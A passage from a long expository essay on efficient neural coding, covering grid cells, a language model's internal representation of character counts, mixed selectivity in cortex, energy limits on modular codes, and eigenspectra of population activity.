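With σ = 0.01 and a gap of ten times the noise, the error is 0.01 in one dimension, 0.001 in two and 0.0001 in three. Three copies of the number would only reduce it to 0.006. Solving for r gives the number of dimensions needed for a precision of ε:

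r ≈ 1 + ln(σ/ε)/ln(1/(cσ)).

A quantity should therefore get more dimensions when the task requires more precision or when the layer is noisier, as long as cσ stays below 1.

### Place cells and grid cells

Rats and mice seem to have both a simple and a winding code for position. A place cell in the hippocampus typically fires in one part of an enclosure. A grid cell in the nearby entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a regular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The lattices within a module are shifted relative to each other but have the same spacing, so each module signals position only up to a whole number of periods.

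Suppose an animal runs along a track marked in equal steps, and three grid-cell modules have periods of 3, 4 and 5 steps. At position 38, the modules signal the remainders 2, 2 and 3. No other position from 0 to 59 gives the same three remainders, so 12 cells, one for each possible remainder in each module, can distinguish 60 positions that would otherwise need 60 place cells. *From A to Z* describes grid cells as a residue number system and notes that, under certain assumptions, capacity is greatest when no two periods share a common factor. With periods of 3, 4 and 6, for example, the remainders would repeat after 12 positions.

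The code is fragile if it uses its whole range. If the third remainder slips from 3 to 4, the decoded position jumps from 38 to 14. But if the track has only positions 0 to 11, the first two modules are enough to specify the position, and the third can correct errors. At position 2, all three remainders are 2. If the third slips to 3, they decode to position 38, which is off the track, and the closest valid combination is that of position 2.

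Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) calculated how much precision such a code can add. They compared grid cells to an equal number of single-peaked cells using Fisher information, which measures how sharply responses change with position relative to their noise. Its inverse is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. On a track of length R, with periods of about λ, the grid cells have (R/λ)² times as much Fisher information. For periods of 50 cm and a track of 10 m, that is 400 times as much, which would allow errors 20 times smaller. Error correction reduces this advantage. If only half of the modules improve local precision, errors could be about 14 times smaller.

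They illustrated the difference by putting images through 20 rounds of noise and decoding, using 900 neurons to encode each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Their noise settings imply an error of about 6 brightness levels per round for the single-peaked code and about 0.6 for the grid code, if the grid code makes no jumps. The single-peaked code left the images badly degraded, while the grid code kept them close to the originals. Errors build up in the same way in path integration, in which an animal updates its estimated position from its own movements.

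Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, studied modules that refine a position step by step. The first module covers the whole range with single-peaked cells. If each module has an error of 1/√J as a fraction of its period, the next period should be

λ_{k+1} = Cλ_k/√J,

where C is a safety factor. With √J = 100 and C = 20, three modules have periods of 1, 0.2 and 0.04 and errors of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004. Putting all the cells into one place code gives an error of 0.006. The error of the nested code falls exponentially with the number of modules. It follows the same formula as the winding curve, with 1/√J as the noise and modules in place of dimensions.

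Their simulations also showed Shannon's threshold. With C = 20, the error fell as modules were added, staying close to the limit set by the Fisher information. With C = 1, the Fisher information predicted an even smaller error, but the actual error stopped improving because the first module was too imprecise to identify the correct repeat of the second module's pattern. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* similarly warns that Fisher information can greatly overestimate precision when cells have several firing peaks. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) give the geometric reason in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. Fisher information measures only how fast the curve moves locally, not whether distant stretches of it come close together.

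The exact spacings of grid cell modules are weak evidence for efficient coding. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that with noisy neurons and a realistic number of modules, even random spacings give a nearly optimal range. *An Efficient Coding Theory for a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (2016) makes the more distinctive prediction that, for an animal moving at random, the modules with the smallest spacings should contain the most cells, and the number of cells per module should fall geometrically as the spacing grows.

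Scarcity of neurons also isn't enough to produce grids. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reports optimisations of a nonnegative code for position, with and without the requirement that the code support path integration. With more neurons than positions, place cells were always best. With fewer neurons, the best code depended on the loss and the task:

| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
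| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

The regular lattice therefore comes from the need to compute with the code, which an efficient coding theory that considers only storage would leave out. The nonlinear loss favours identifying a position by a combination of cells.

### How a language model counts characters

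Language models also have to keep track of position, because many documents break their lines at a fixed width and the model has to predict those breaks. It receives text as tokens, chunks that vary in length and don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's activations.

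The number of characters since the last line break is a single quantity, here ranging from 1 to 150. The average activation vectors for each count, taken after an early layer, lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components contain 95% of their variance. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an extrinsic dimension of about 6.

A sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, described the same curve with ten features. Each feature is active over a range of counts, much as a place cell is active over a stretch of track, and two or three are active at a time. One responds at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Interpolating between the ten features reproduces the 150 averages closely, so the ten features together represent one continuous quantity. Anyone who estimated the number of features in a layer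 by counting them this way would count this quantity ten times.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the count from the activations. After layer 1, the probes had a typical error of 5 characters. A linear regression explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, which means a similar error of 4 or 5 characters. The regression can combine all the dimensions of the curve into one estimate, so its accuracy doesn't show that a one-dimensional code would work as well.

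Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The second intervention used a prompt that was 42 characters into a line of about 50, so the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true character count with the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

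The model also represents how many characters remain in the line, which it uses to place line breaks. For values below 40, two principal components contain 92% of the variance. Three attention heads, units that copy information between positions in the text, each contribute a nearly straight piece of the curve these values form. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the three separates all the values. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the smaller number of dimensions to the smaller range, which agrees with the formula for r because a smaller range needs less relative precision.

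### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for two nearby counts point in similar directions. As the counts move apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and it corresponds to ripples in the curve the vectors trace.

Their first explanation starts from an ideal pattern in which each count is similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all other counts. This pattern fits easily in 150 dimensions. To use fewer, they keep only the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues, which gives the closest approximation in squared error. If the counts form a circle, so that similarity depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Keeping only some of them truncates a Fourier series, which makes the approximation overshoot.

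With five dimensions and a very narrow ideal peak, the similarity at an angular separation of Δ is close to

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

The cosine similarity between two points' vectors starts at 1 when the points coincide, falls to 0 at 72° apart and −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. The vectors trace a curve √2 times as long as a plain circle of unit vectors, so noise causes smaller local errors. But opposite points are only 1.26 apart, compared with 2 on the plain circle. The ripples in similarity are therefore a mild form of Shannon's winding.

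The other explanation comes from a physical simulation. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, arranged in a ring. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, a range roughly matching the probe's error, and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction made the curve bend more. With many points and a very narrow zone, it approached a space-filling curve, which is not smooth.

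In three dimensions, the simulation produced a curve like the seam of a baseball. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) had reported similar shapes for colours and dates in text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) from an OpenAI model, and for twentieth-century years in activations from GPT-2 small. In Mistral 7B, the curves for months and weekdays look like circles in two dimensions but weave up and down in a third.

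### Does efficiency explain the number six?

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal because these curves balance the number of dimensions against keeping values distinct. Their two arguments show that a curve should ripple if it has to fit into a few dimensions and represent nearby values similarly. But both arguments take the number of dimensions as an input. The approximation used five and the simulation used six, and the simulation can run with anything from three to eight. The arguments also don't derive the desired similarity from a loss. In Shannon's account, neighbouring points don't attract each other and should be as far apart as the noise and the available space allow.

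The probe's error doesn't determine the number of dimensions either. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, an error of 5 characters means the activations carry at least 2.9 bits about the count. By the Gaussian capacity formula, this much information could be carried by one dimension with a signal-to-noise ratio of 52, two with a ratio of 6.3 each, or six with a ratio of 0.94 each. Predicting six dimensions would require measuring the noise in the layer and the precision that later layers need, and finding the curve that best suits both.

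The count of six also depends on the method used. Six components contain 95% of the variance of the average activations, but only 82% of the variance of the probes' weights. A higher or lower cut-off would give a different number for the same curve.

A comparison across layers is better evidence for efficient coding. As the model refines its estimate of the count over the first few layers, the similarity between counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger. Shannon's account predicts this, because a less noisy quantity can be encoded on a more winding curve. It could also be efficient that the ten features' ranges widen at higher counts, since every line has a tenth character but only long lines have a 140th. But errors in adding up token lengths may grow with the count, which would also widen the ranges.

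### Dimensions for computing

The extra dimensions may be there because the model has to compute with the count. To detect the end of a line, it compares the current count with the line width. An attention head makes such comparisons by applying linear maps to two vectors and taking their dot product. If both quantities were single numbers x and y, the dot product would be proportional to xy, which simply grows with both and has no peak where they match. If they are angles on a circle, the dot product is

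cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ),

which is largest when the angles are equal. Rotating one circle first moves the peak to any chosen difference.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before a head applies its linear maps, the vectors for counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, a count is almost perfectly aligned with a width slightly larger than itself, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they locate the end of the line more precisely than one head could.

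A shift requires a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Curves made of sines and cosines allow this, because the map can rotate each pair of dimensions by the appropriate angle. The curves from the particle simulation generally don't allow it. Haiku's curve does, and sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The need for a shift therefore explains why Haiku's curve is close to one made of sines and cosines, which packing points on a sphere leaves unexplained, just as path integration explains the regular lattice of grid cells.

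Reading out several functions of one quantity also takes extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues note that a gentle arc is enough if later layers only need to read out the value z linearly. If those layers also need z², z³ and higher powers, the curve has to bend through additional dimensions. On this account, the number of dimensions depends on how many different functions later layers use, even without noise. An efficient coding model could include this requirement in its loss, but a theory of precision alone doesn't predict it.

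### Curves that come from the data

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation that does not rely on scarcity. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, they trace circles and ripples to how often words occur together. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mostly on the time between them. Simple word-embedding models learn a co-occurrence table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the table's entries depend only on the time between months, these eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. The lowest-frequency pair forms the circle of months, and the higher-frequency pairs form the ripples.

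Their theory also predicts the size of each ripple. Let the months be evenly spaced on a loop of length 2, and let their association fall exponentially over a distance ℓ. The n-th pair of components then has a variance proportional to

2ℓ/(1 + ℓ²π²n²).

The second pair therefore has at least a quarter of the first pair's variance. A similar formula for quantities with two ends, such as historical years, predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and in the internal activations of a large language model.

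The ideal similarity table in Gurnee and colleagues' first argument and this co-occurrence table produce the same kind of curve for the same mathematical reason, so ripples alone can't show which explanation is right. Karkada and colleagues derived their curves for embeddings with as many dimensions as the table requires, so ripples can appear without any shortage of dimensions. When there is a shortage, keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is equivalent to dropping the weakest components in a linear encoder, so the two accounts partly agree.

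The circle of months is also robust. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a table of 25,000 words and still recovered the months in the right order with 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words were not. Because this redundancy is already in the language, a code may be robust even if training did nothing to make it so.

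The theory is so far less developed for character counts, which aren't words and have no co-occurrence table of this kind. If its formula for open curves applied to them, six components could contain at most about 91% of the variance. The measured 95% suggests that the similarity between counts changes more smoothly than an exponential.

Years don't fit perfect symmetry either. Modell and colleagues compared distance along the curve with distance in time and found a correlation of 0.97. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were further apart. The correlation rose to 0.99 on a logarithmic scale of years before GPT-2's release in 2019. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. A code that maximises information would produce this spacing if recent years were about six times as common in the training text as those around 1900, but Modell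 and colleagues didn't compare the spacing with frequencies.

Retraining a model on the same data with different amounts of internal noise could distinguish between the explanations. If the curve reflects the data, the relative sizes of the ripples should stay the same. If the curve is a tradeoff between precision and jumps, the fastest ripples should disappear as the noise increases.

### What noise does to curvature

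In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) ran a related experiment on small networks. Each input was two angles, given as their sines and cosines. The network had to report whether exactly one angle lay in a given half of the circle. The experimenters added random noise to the angles during training.

As the two angles vary, the hidden activations trace out a surface. Without noise, training stretched this surface near the boundaries between the half-circles and folded it near the centres of the half-circles, where the exact angle doesn't matter. More noise reduced the stretching at the boundaries and the curvature near the centres, and above a certain noise level that curvature became negative. The networks' outputs also changed more gradually at the boundaries, closely matching the probabilities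 an ideal observer would assign.

The effect is in the direction Shannon's account predicts, which is that a noisier code should bend less. But Brandon and colleagues measured the intrinsic curvature of a surface, which a single curve doesn't have, and their networks had to classify the angles rather than report them precisely. Their noise also entered before the encoder. In Shannon's account it enters after the encoder, where a straighter curve can prevent large errors.

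## Does the brain mix features for the same reason?

Many neurons in the brain have mixed selectivity: they respond to combinations of task variables, such as what an animal sees and what it has to do next. They resemble the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks, but neuroscientists usually explain the mixing as a way to give a linear readout more dimensions to work with or to protect the code from noise, rather than as superposition. Sharing dimensions helps when dimensions are scarce and features are rarely active. Neither condition holds in the best-known experiments, where the recorded neurons far outnumber the variables and every variable has a value on every trial.

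### More dimensions for a linear readout

Suppose an animal sees two cues, each either A or B, and has to respond when they match. Neuron x fires when the first cue is A, and neuron y fires when the second cue is A. Matching cues give the activities (1, 1) and (0, 0), and mismatched cues give (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted sum of x and y can be above a threshold for both matches and below it for both mismatches, because the sums for the two matches add up to the same total as the sums for the two mismatches.

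A third neuron z that fires only when both cues are A solves the problem, since x + y − 2z is 0 for matches and 1 for mismatches. This neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity because its response is not a sum of separate responses to the two cues. A neuron that added x and y would also have mixed selectivity, but it wouldn't help, because the readout can already do that addition. With z, the four activity patterns span three dimensions instead of lying in a plane, so a linear readout can make all 16 possible yes-or-no classifications of them, compared with 14 before.

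Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for extra dimensions of this kind in 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials it then judged whether a new sequence was the same, and in others it looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

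Noise makes it hard to count the dimensions of neural activity directly, so Rigotti and colleagues counted classifications instead. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to assign yes or no to 24 conditions. They estimated how many of these a linear readout could reproduce on trials not used to train it, and took the base-2 logarithm as the number of dimensions. During the delay after the second object, the estimate reached 24, the maximum. For simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, with the same amount of noise, the estimate was below 8.

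The estimate grows with the number of neurons. For populations larger than 237, Rigotti and colleagues resampled their data, making extra neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This method assumes that the brain has similar neurons for every labelling. They checked that it didn't add artificial dimensions. They also pooled neurons recorded at different times, which ignores any noise that neurons share. The result is therefore best read as an estimate for a large population of neurons like these.

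The extra dimensions seemed to matter for behaviour. The trials where the monkeys had to look at the objects in order had 12 conditions, and the estimated number of dimensions was close to 12 when the monkeys were right but much lower when they made mistakes. A decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and mistaken trials. The drop persisted when the analysis removed the linear part of each neuron's selectivity, and disappeared when it removed the nonlinear part. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the monkeys needed the combinations and not just the separate variables. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found more neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in prefrontal than in parietal cortex during a working memory task.

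None of this is superposition. The task had 24 conditions, so the estimate could not exceed 24 whatever the 237 neurons represented, and the experiment could not have found more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of features a given decoder can recover per dimension. Even if each condition counts as a separate feature, there are only about 0.1 features per neuron.

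### Mixing as protection against noise

Mixing can also make a code more reliable without using more energy. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) studied stimuli with K features that each take one of n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features. At O = 1 every neuron responds to a single feature, and at O = K every neuron responds to one complete stimulus.

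The smallest case has two shapes and two colours. At O = 1 a red square activates the "red" neuron and the "square" neuron. A red triangle activates "red" and "triangle", so two of the four neurons differ and the squared distance between the responses is 2. At O = 2 there is one neuron for each coloured shape. The squared distance is still 2, because one neuron switches off and another switches on, but only one neuron is active at a time, so the response uses half as much energy. If the mixed code spends the saving on stronger responses, the patterns end up √2 times further apart for the same energy. In general, the squared distance between the closest responses, per unit of energy, is

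2O/K.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each neuron and a total energy of V, the chance of decoding the wrong stimulus is about

N Q(√(OV/2K)/σ),

where Q is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a given value and N is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance. The table applies this formula to three features with five values each, when √V/σ is 9.

| Order of mixing | Neurons needed | Squared distance per unit of energy | Chance of an error |
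| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 2 | 1 in 82 million |

The fully mixed code makes over 100,000 times fewer errors, but it needs eight times as many neurons. That makes it closer to the redundant codes used for noisy channels than to superposition, which does the opposite by saving dimensions and accepting interference.

The advantage of mixed codes depends on what the theory counts as energy use. Johnston and colleagues measure energy by squared firing rates, so one neuron that fires ten spikes uses about as much as two that fire about seven each, and spreading a response over more neurons takes no extra energy. When they also counted the energy needed to keep neurons alive, at least one mixed code still beat the unmixed one as long as the total energy was at least n²K², the square of the number of neurons in the unmixed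 code.

How much mixing is best also depends on the loss. In a fully mixed code all stimuli are equally far apart, so a stimulus can be mistaken for a very different one. When Johnston and colleagues penalised the squared size of mistakes instead of their number, less mixed codes did better at low energy. Neurons that respond to a range of similar values reduce this problem by making the most likely mistakes smaller.

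Johnston and colleagues then looked for mixing in a task where a linear readout would not need it. Monkeys sorted directions of motion into two categories and, on some trials, also made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons in a parietal area, 40 responded to at least one of the two variables separately and 31 to at least one combination. They take this as evidence that the brain mixes variables for reliability. They infer this by elimination, though, and also point out that randomly connected neurons naturally produce mixed selectivity, so some of the mixing may serve no purpose in this task.

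### Mixing that makes stimuli harder to separate

When an animal sees two objects at once, many cortical neurons respond with roughly a weighted average of their responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, found that this kind of mixing can severely reduce the precision with which a decoder can recover the separate objects. They illustrate the problem with two neurons that respond to stimuli s₁ and s₂:

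r₁ = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂ + noise

At w = 1 each neuron carries one stimulus. If the noise is independent and has variance σ², solving the two equations for s₁ gives an estimate with variance

σ²(w² + (1 − w)²)/(2w − 1)².

This variance is σ² at w = 1, 1.9σ² at w = 0.8 and 13σ² at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5 both neurons carry the same average, and no decoder can separate the stimuli. If the two neurons share much of their noise, the variance increases less, because the noise largely cancels in the difference between their responses. With a noise correlation of 0.9, the variance at w = 0.6 is only 2.2σ².

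Orhan and Ma also simulated thousands of neurons with realistic responses and noise. Precision fell more when they went from no mixing to equal mixing than when they halved the strength of all responses or doubled the noise variance. The loss from mixing was greatest for similar stimuli and grew with the number of objects, but some variation in the weights from neuron to neuron reduced it. They suggest that the large effect of mixing explains why attention works mainly by selecting one object, which reduces the mixing, and not by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

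Some linear mixing loses no precision. For two neurons with independent noise, Orhan and Ma found that the best weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles. Neurons that each carry one stimulus meet this condition, and so do neurons that carry 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂ and 0.71s₁ − 0.71s₂. Both pairs allow an estimate of each stimulus with variance σ². Weighted averages lose precision because their weights are all positive, so the directions of the two stimuli overlap.

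Johnston and colleagues' result is compatible with Orhan and Ma's because the neurons in Johnston's study respond to conjunctions, which add dimensions and push the activity patterns apart. Orhan and Ma's neurons average the stimuli, which adds no dimensions and pushes the patterns together. Rigotti and colleagues made the same distinction, finding that only the nonlinear part of the mixing accounted for the drop in dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes. They also argued that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to variables irrelevant to the task, so conjunctions also have a drawback.

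Whether conjunctions help also depends on what a later stage has to read. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on the combination of a remembered cue and a visible one. In simulations, a mixed population encoded this combination better than an unmixed population of the same size, but encoded each individual cue less well.

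That seems to contradict Johnston and colleagues, who found that mixing helps even when a decoder reads only one feature. The constraint on energy may explain the difference. If every neuron in the shape-and-colour example has the same maximum firing rate, the patterns are equally far apart in both codes, because the mixed code can't use the energy it saves on higher firing rates. A decoder of the mixed code can then mistake red for blue in two ways, by confusing a red square with either a blue square or a blue triangle, while a decoder of the unmixed code can do so only by confusing the two colour neurons.

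### When separate neurons save energy

Some neurons in the brain do respond to just one variable, and a limit on energy can explain that too. Firing rates can't be negative, so a neuron that represents a variable with both positive and negative values needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its activity from falling below zero. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that mixing independent variables raises this baseline if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables and the population's total variance is fixed. Under these conditions, the code that uses the least energy has each neuron represent at most one variable.

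Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If a separate neuron encodes each source, with activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, neither activity goes below zero. Their energy, the sum of their average squared activities, is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67, where 1/3 is the variance and 1 is the squared baseline. The neurons could instead encode the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, from which a linear readout recovers the sources equally well. But each mixture can fall to −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2, which raises the energy to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67.

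Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that whether neurons mix sources depends on which extreme values occur together. Suppose the absolute values of the same two sources never add up to more than 1, so that their possible combinations form a diamond instead of a square. The sources are still uncorrelated, but (s₁ + s₂)/√2 can now go no lower than −0.71, so the mixed neurons need a much smaller baseline.

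| Possible combinations of the sources | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | 2.33 | 1.33 |

For uncorrelated sources with the same range, Dorrell and colleagues' exact condition is that separate neurons are best if a certain circle fits inside the smallest convex shape containing all the data points. The circle is centered on the mean, and its radius is the distance from the mean to the lowest value of either source. In the example, if all four corners of the square are cut off equally, separate neurons remain best until the sum of the two sources can no longer go below about −1.41. For correlated sources, the circle becomes an ellipse. If the sources can reach every combination of their extreme values, separate neurons are best even when the sources are strongly correlated.

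The condition can depend on a single data point. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one point changed the best code from separate to mixed neurons. A rare input can matter this much because the theory requires activity to stay above zero and the readout to be exact on every input. A real neuron could stay silent on the rare input and lose a little information about it.

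This theory is compatible with Johnston and colleagues' finding that mixing saves energy, even though both concern non-negative neurons and independent features. The theorems by Dorrell and colleagues allow only linear functions of the sources, which excludes conjunctions, and include no noise, so moving activity patterns further apart has no benefit. Separate neurons use the least energy of any linear code that represents independent sources exactly. Conjunctions become worthwhile when noise makes it useful to move the patterns further apart.

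The theorem on range also assumes more neurons than sources, so a shortage of neurons never forces sources to share them. Sparse, independent features like those in toy models can take every combination of their extreme values, so each should get its own neuron if there are enough. An energy limit therefore doesn't favour superposition by itself, and sharing neurons is useful only when layers are narrow.

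### Trained networks and grid cells

Both groups tested the theory on trained networks. Whittington and colleagues first trained small linear networks to compute outputs that depended on six independent sources. They penalised activity and large weights and kept the activity non-negative. With all these constraints, each neuron specialised in a single source, but removing any one constraint led to neurons that mixed sources. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity didn't separate the sources. In deeper networks whose inputs depended nonlinearly on the sources, neurons in the early layers still mixed the sources and those in the later layers separated them, probably because the early layers had to do the nonlinear computation first.

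When a network receives only mixtures of the sources, the theory needs more assumptions than Whittington and colleagues originally stated. Their corrected theorem requires the neurons to be linear functions of the hidden sources, the readout weights to have a fixed total size, and the mixtures to keep the sources' directions at right angles. The theorem doesn't cover more complicated networks, but the experiments suggest that separation also occurs in them.

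Dorrell and colleagues tested the importance of range more directly. They trained a nonlinear network to report which of nine regions of an image contained a single bright pixel, and which of nine positions the pixel occupied within that region. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden neurons specialised in either region or position. Removing combinations of extreme values made the neurons increasingly mix the two, but removing the combinations along the diagonal didn't. Correlations that preserved the full range also produced less mixing than removing extreme combinations did, even when the mutual information between region and position was the same. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder. Dorrell and colleagues also report that in recurrent networks, which carry their activity from one time step to the next, range predicted whether neurons specialised.

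These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, because the experimenters changed the range and the correlations separately. The evidence from brains is less direct. In one study the patterns of grid cells warped towards rewarded places, and in another they didn't. Dorrell and colleagues explain the difference by the range of positions and rewards in each experiment. Separate neurons for position and reward should save energy if rewards can occur anywhere, but mixed neurons may use less if rewards occur only in certain places. Whittington and colleagues make a similar argument about objects. When objects move between contexts, an animal's location doesn't predict where it is relative to an object, so grid cells should be separate from object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. The argument explains results that already existed, so a stronger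 test would be to change the range of reward locations for the same animal and record the same cells.

### Smell as compressed sensing

Smell is one of the most likely places to find true superposition. Humans have about 400 types of odour receptor, and most types respond to many different molecules. There are at least thousands of molecules to smell, but a typical odour contains only a small fraction of them, so the conditions for compressed sensing are met. The relevant width is the number of receptor types, because the millions of sensory neurons include many copies of each type.

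The earlier formula for compressed sensing gives a rough estimate of how many measurements are needed. If an odour contains 10 of 10,000 possible molecules, recovering their concentrations takes about 10 × ln(1,000) = 69 measurements, times a constant. Four hundred receptor types would be enough if the constant is below about 6. With 100 molecules in the odour, the formula gives 460 before multiplying by the constant, which already exceeds 400. The standard guarantees also assume linear measurements, but real receptors saturate at high concentrations, and they are noisy.

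This calculation concerns only what the receptors could convey. Johnston and colleagues cite theoretical work in which random conjunctive codes let a population represent more distinct stimuli, particularly in the olfactory system. But two mixtures can produce distinguishable activity even if no decoder can list the molecules in them. An animal may not need that list if it only has to recognise food or a predator. Demonstrating superposition would require a decoder that recovers the concentrations of more molecules than there are receptor types, from responses to mixtures it had not seen before.

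### Interpretable directions in recorded neurons

Vision researchers have looked for features that no single neuron represents. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues developed an automated measure of how visually interpretable a direction in activation space is. In both artificial networks and biological recordings, they found directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons, and concluded that superposition may underlie codes in the brain too. *From superposition to sparse codes*, also by Klindt and colleagues, summarises earlier results of this kind from image-recognition networks and recorded responses to images, in which combinations of neurons captured coherent features better, on average, than individual neurons.

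These results are evidence that neurons aren't always the best units for describing a code. They don't show that there are more features than neurons, because feature directions that are merely rotated away from the neurons would produce the same results.

"Superposition" also has an older meaning, which makes such results easy to misread. In 1990 Paul Smolensky used it for codes in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. Klindt and colleagues tested this in a vision network with pictures of a dog, a cat and both animals, among other examples. The representation of the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. The averaging that Orhan and Ma describe in cortex is similar, apart from its scale. But additivity doesn't require more features than neurons, because it also holds when each feature has its own neuron. *A unifying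 framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter meaning, that a system linearly represents more concepts than it has neurons.

The earlier limit on linear decoding suggests a test for the stricter meaning of superposition. For uncorrelated features in m neurons, the shares of variance that the best linear decoders explain can't add up to more than m. A nonlinear decoder can exceed this total, as the ReLU decoder did for two sparse features in one dimension. A recording would therefore show superposition if a nonlinear decoder, tested on new data, explained a total greater than the number of neurons for features that are really uncorrelated.

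For 237 neurons, this would take at least 238 features whose values the experimenter knows, many more than a typical task has. Natural images could supply enough features, but the experimenter would have to label them and account for the correlations between them. Even then, a positive result would apply only to the recorded neurons. Features that share dimensions in a sample of a few hundred neurons may each have their own dimension in a brain area with millions.

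## What do activity spectra say about capacity and smoothness?

A recording of a few hundred or thousand neurons can't reveal how many features a brain area represents, but it can show how the neurons spread their activity over the available dimensions. Their eigenspectrum often comes close to a power law, in which the k-th principal component has variance

λ_k ∝ k^(−α).

When the exponent α is 0, the spectrum is flat and the activity varies equally along every dimension. When α is large, a few components contain nearly all the variance, so the neurons mostly repeat one another's signals. The table shows the effect of α for 10,000 neurons.

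| Exponent α | Components that contain half the variance | Effective dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 2,500 | about 4,000 |
| 1 | 75 | 58 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

If every component has the same noise, a flat spectrum carries the most information for a given total variance. A gentle slope reduces the information only slightly. In a layer of width 1,024 whose components are all well above the noise, the loss under the Gaussian information formula is 0.12 bits per dimension at α = 0.5, 0.74 bits at α = 1 and 3.9 bits at α = 2. Marshall and Kirchner approximate the loss for the whole layer as |α|m log(m/e), which at α = 1 would be 8.6 bits per dimension. Their figure is much higher mainly because an expression of this form holds the largest variance fixed, so a steeper spectrum also has less total variance.

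### Why a smooth code can't be too flat

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argued that a flat spectrum has another cost. A code is smooth if similar stimuli produce similar activity. For stimuli that vary along d dimensions, they proved that a smooth code's variances must fall faster than

k^(−(1 + 2/d)).

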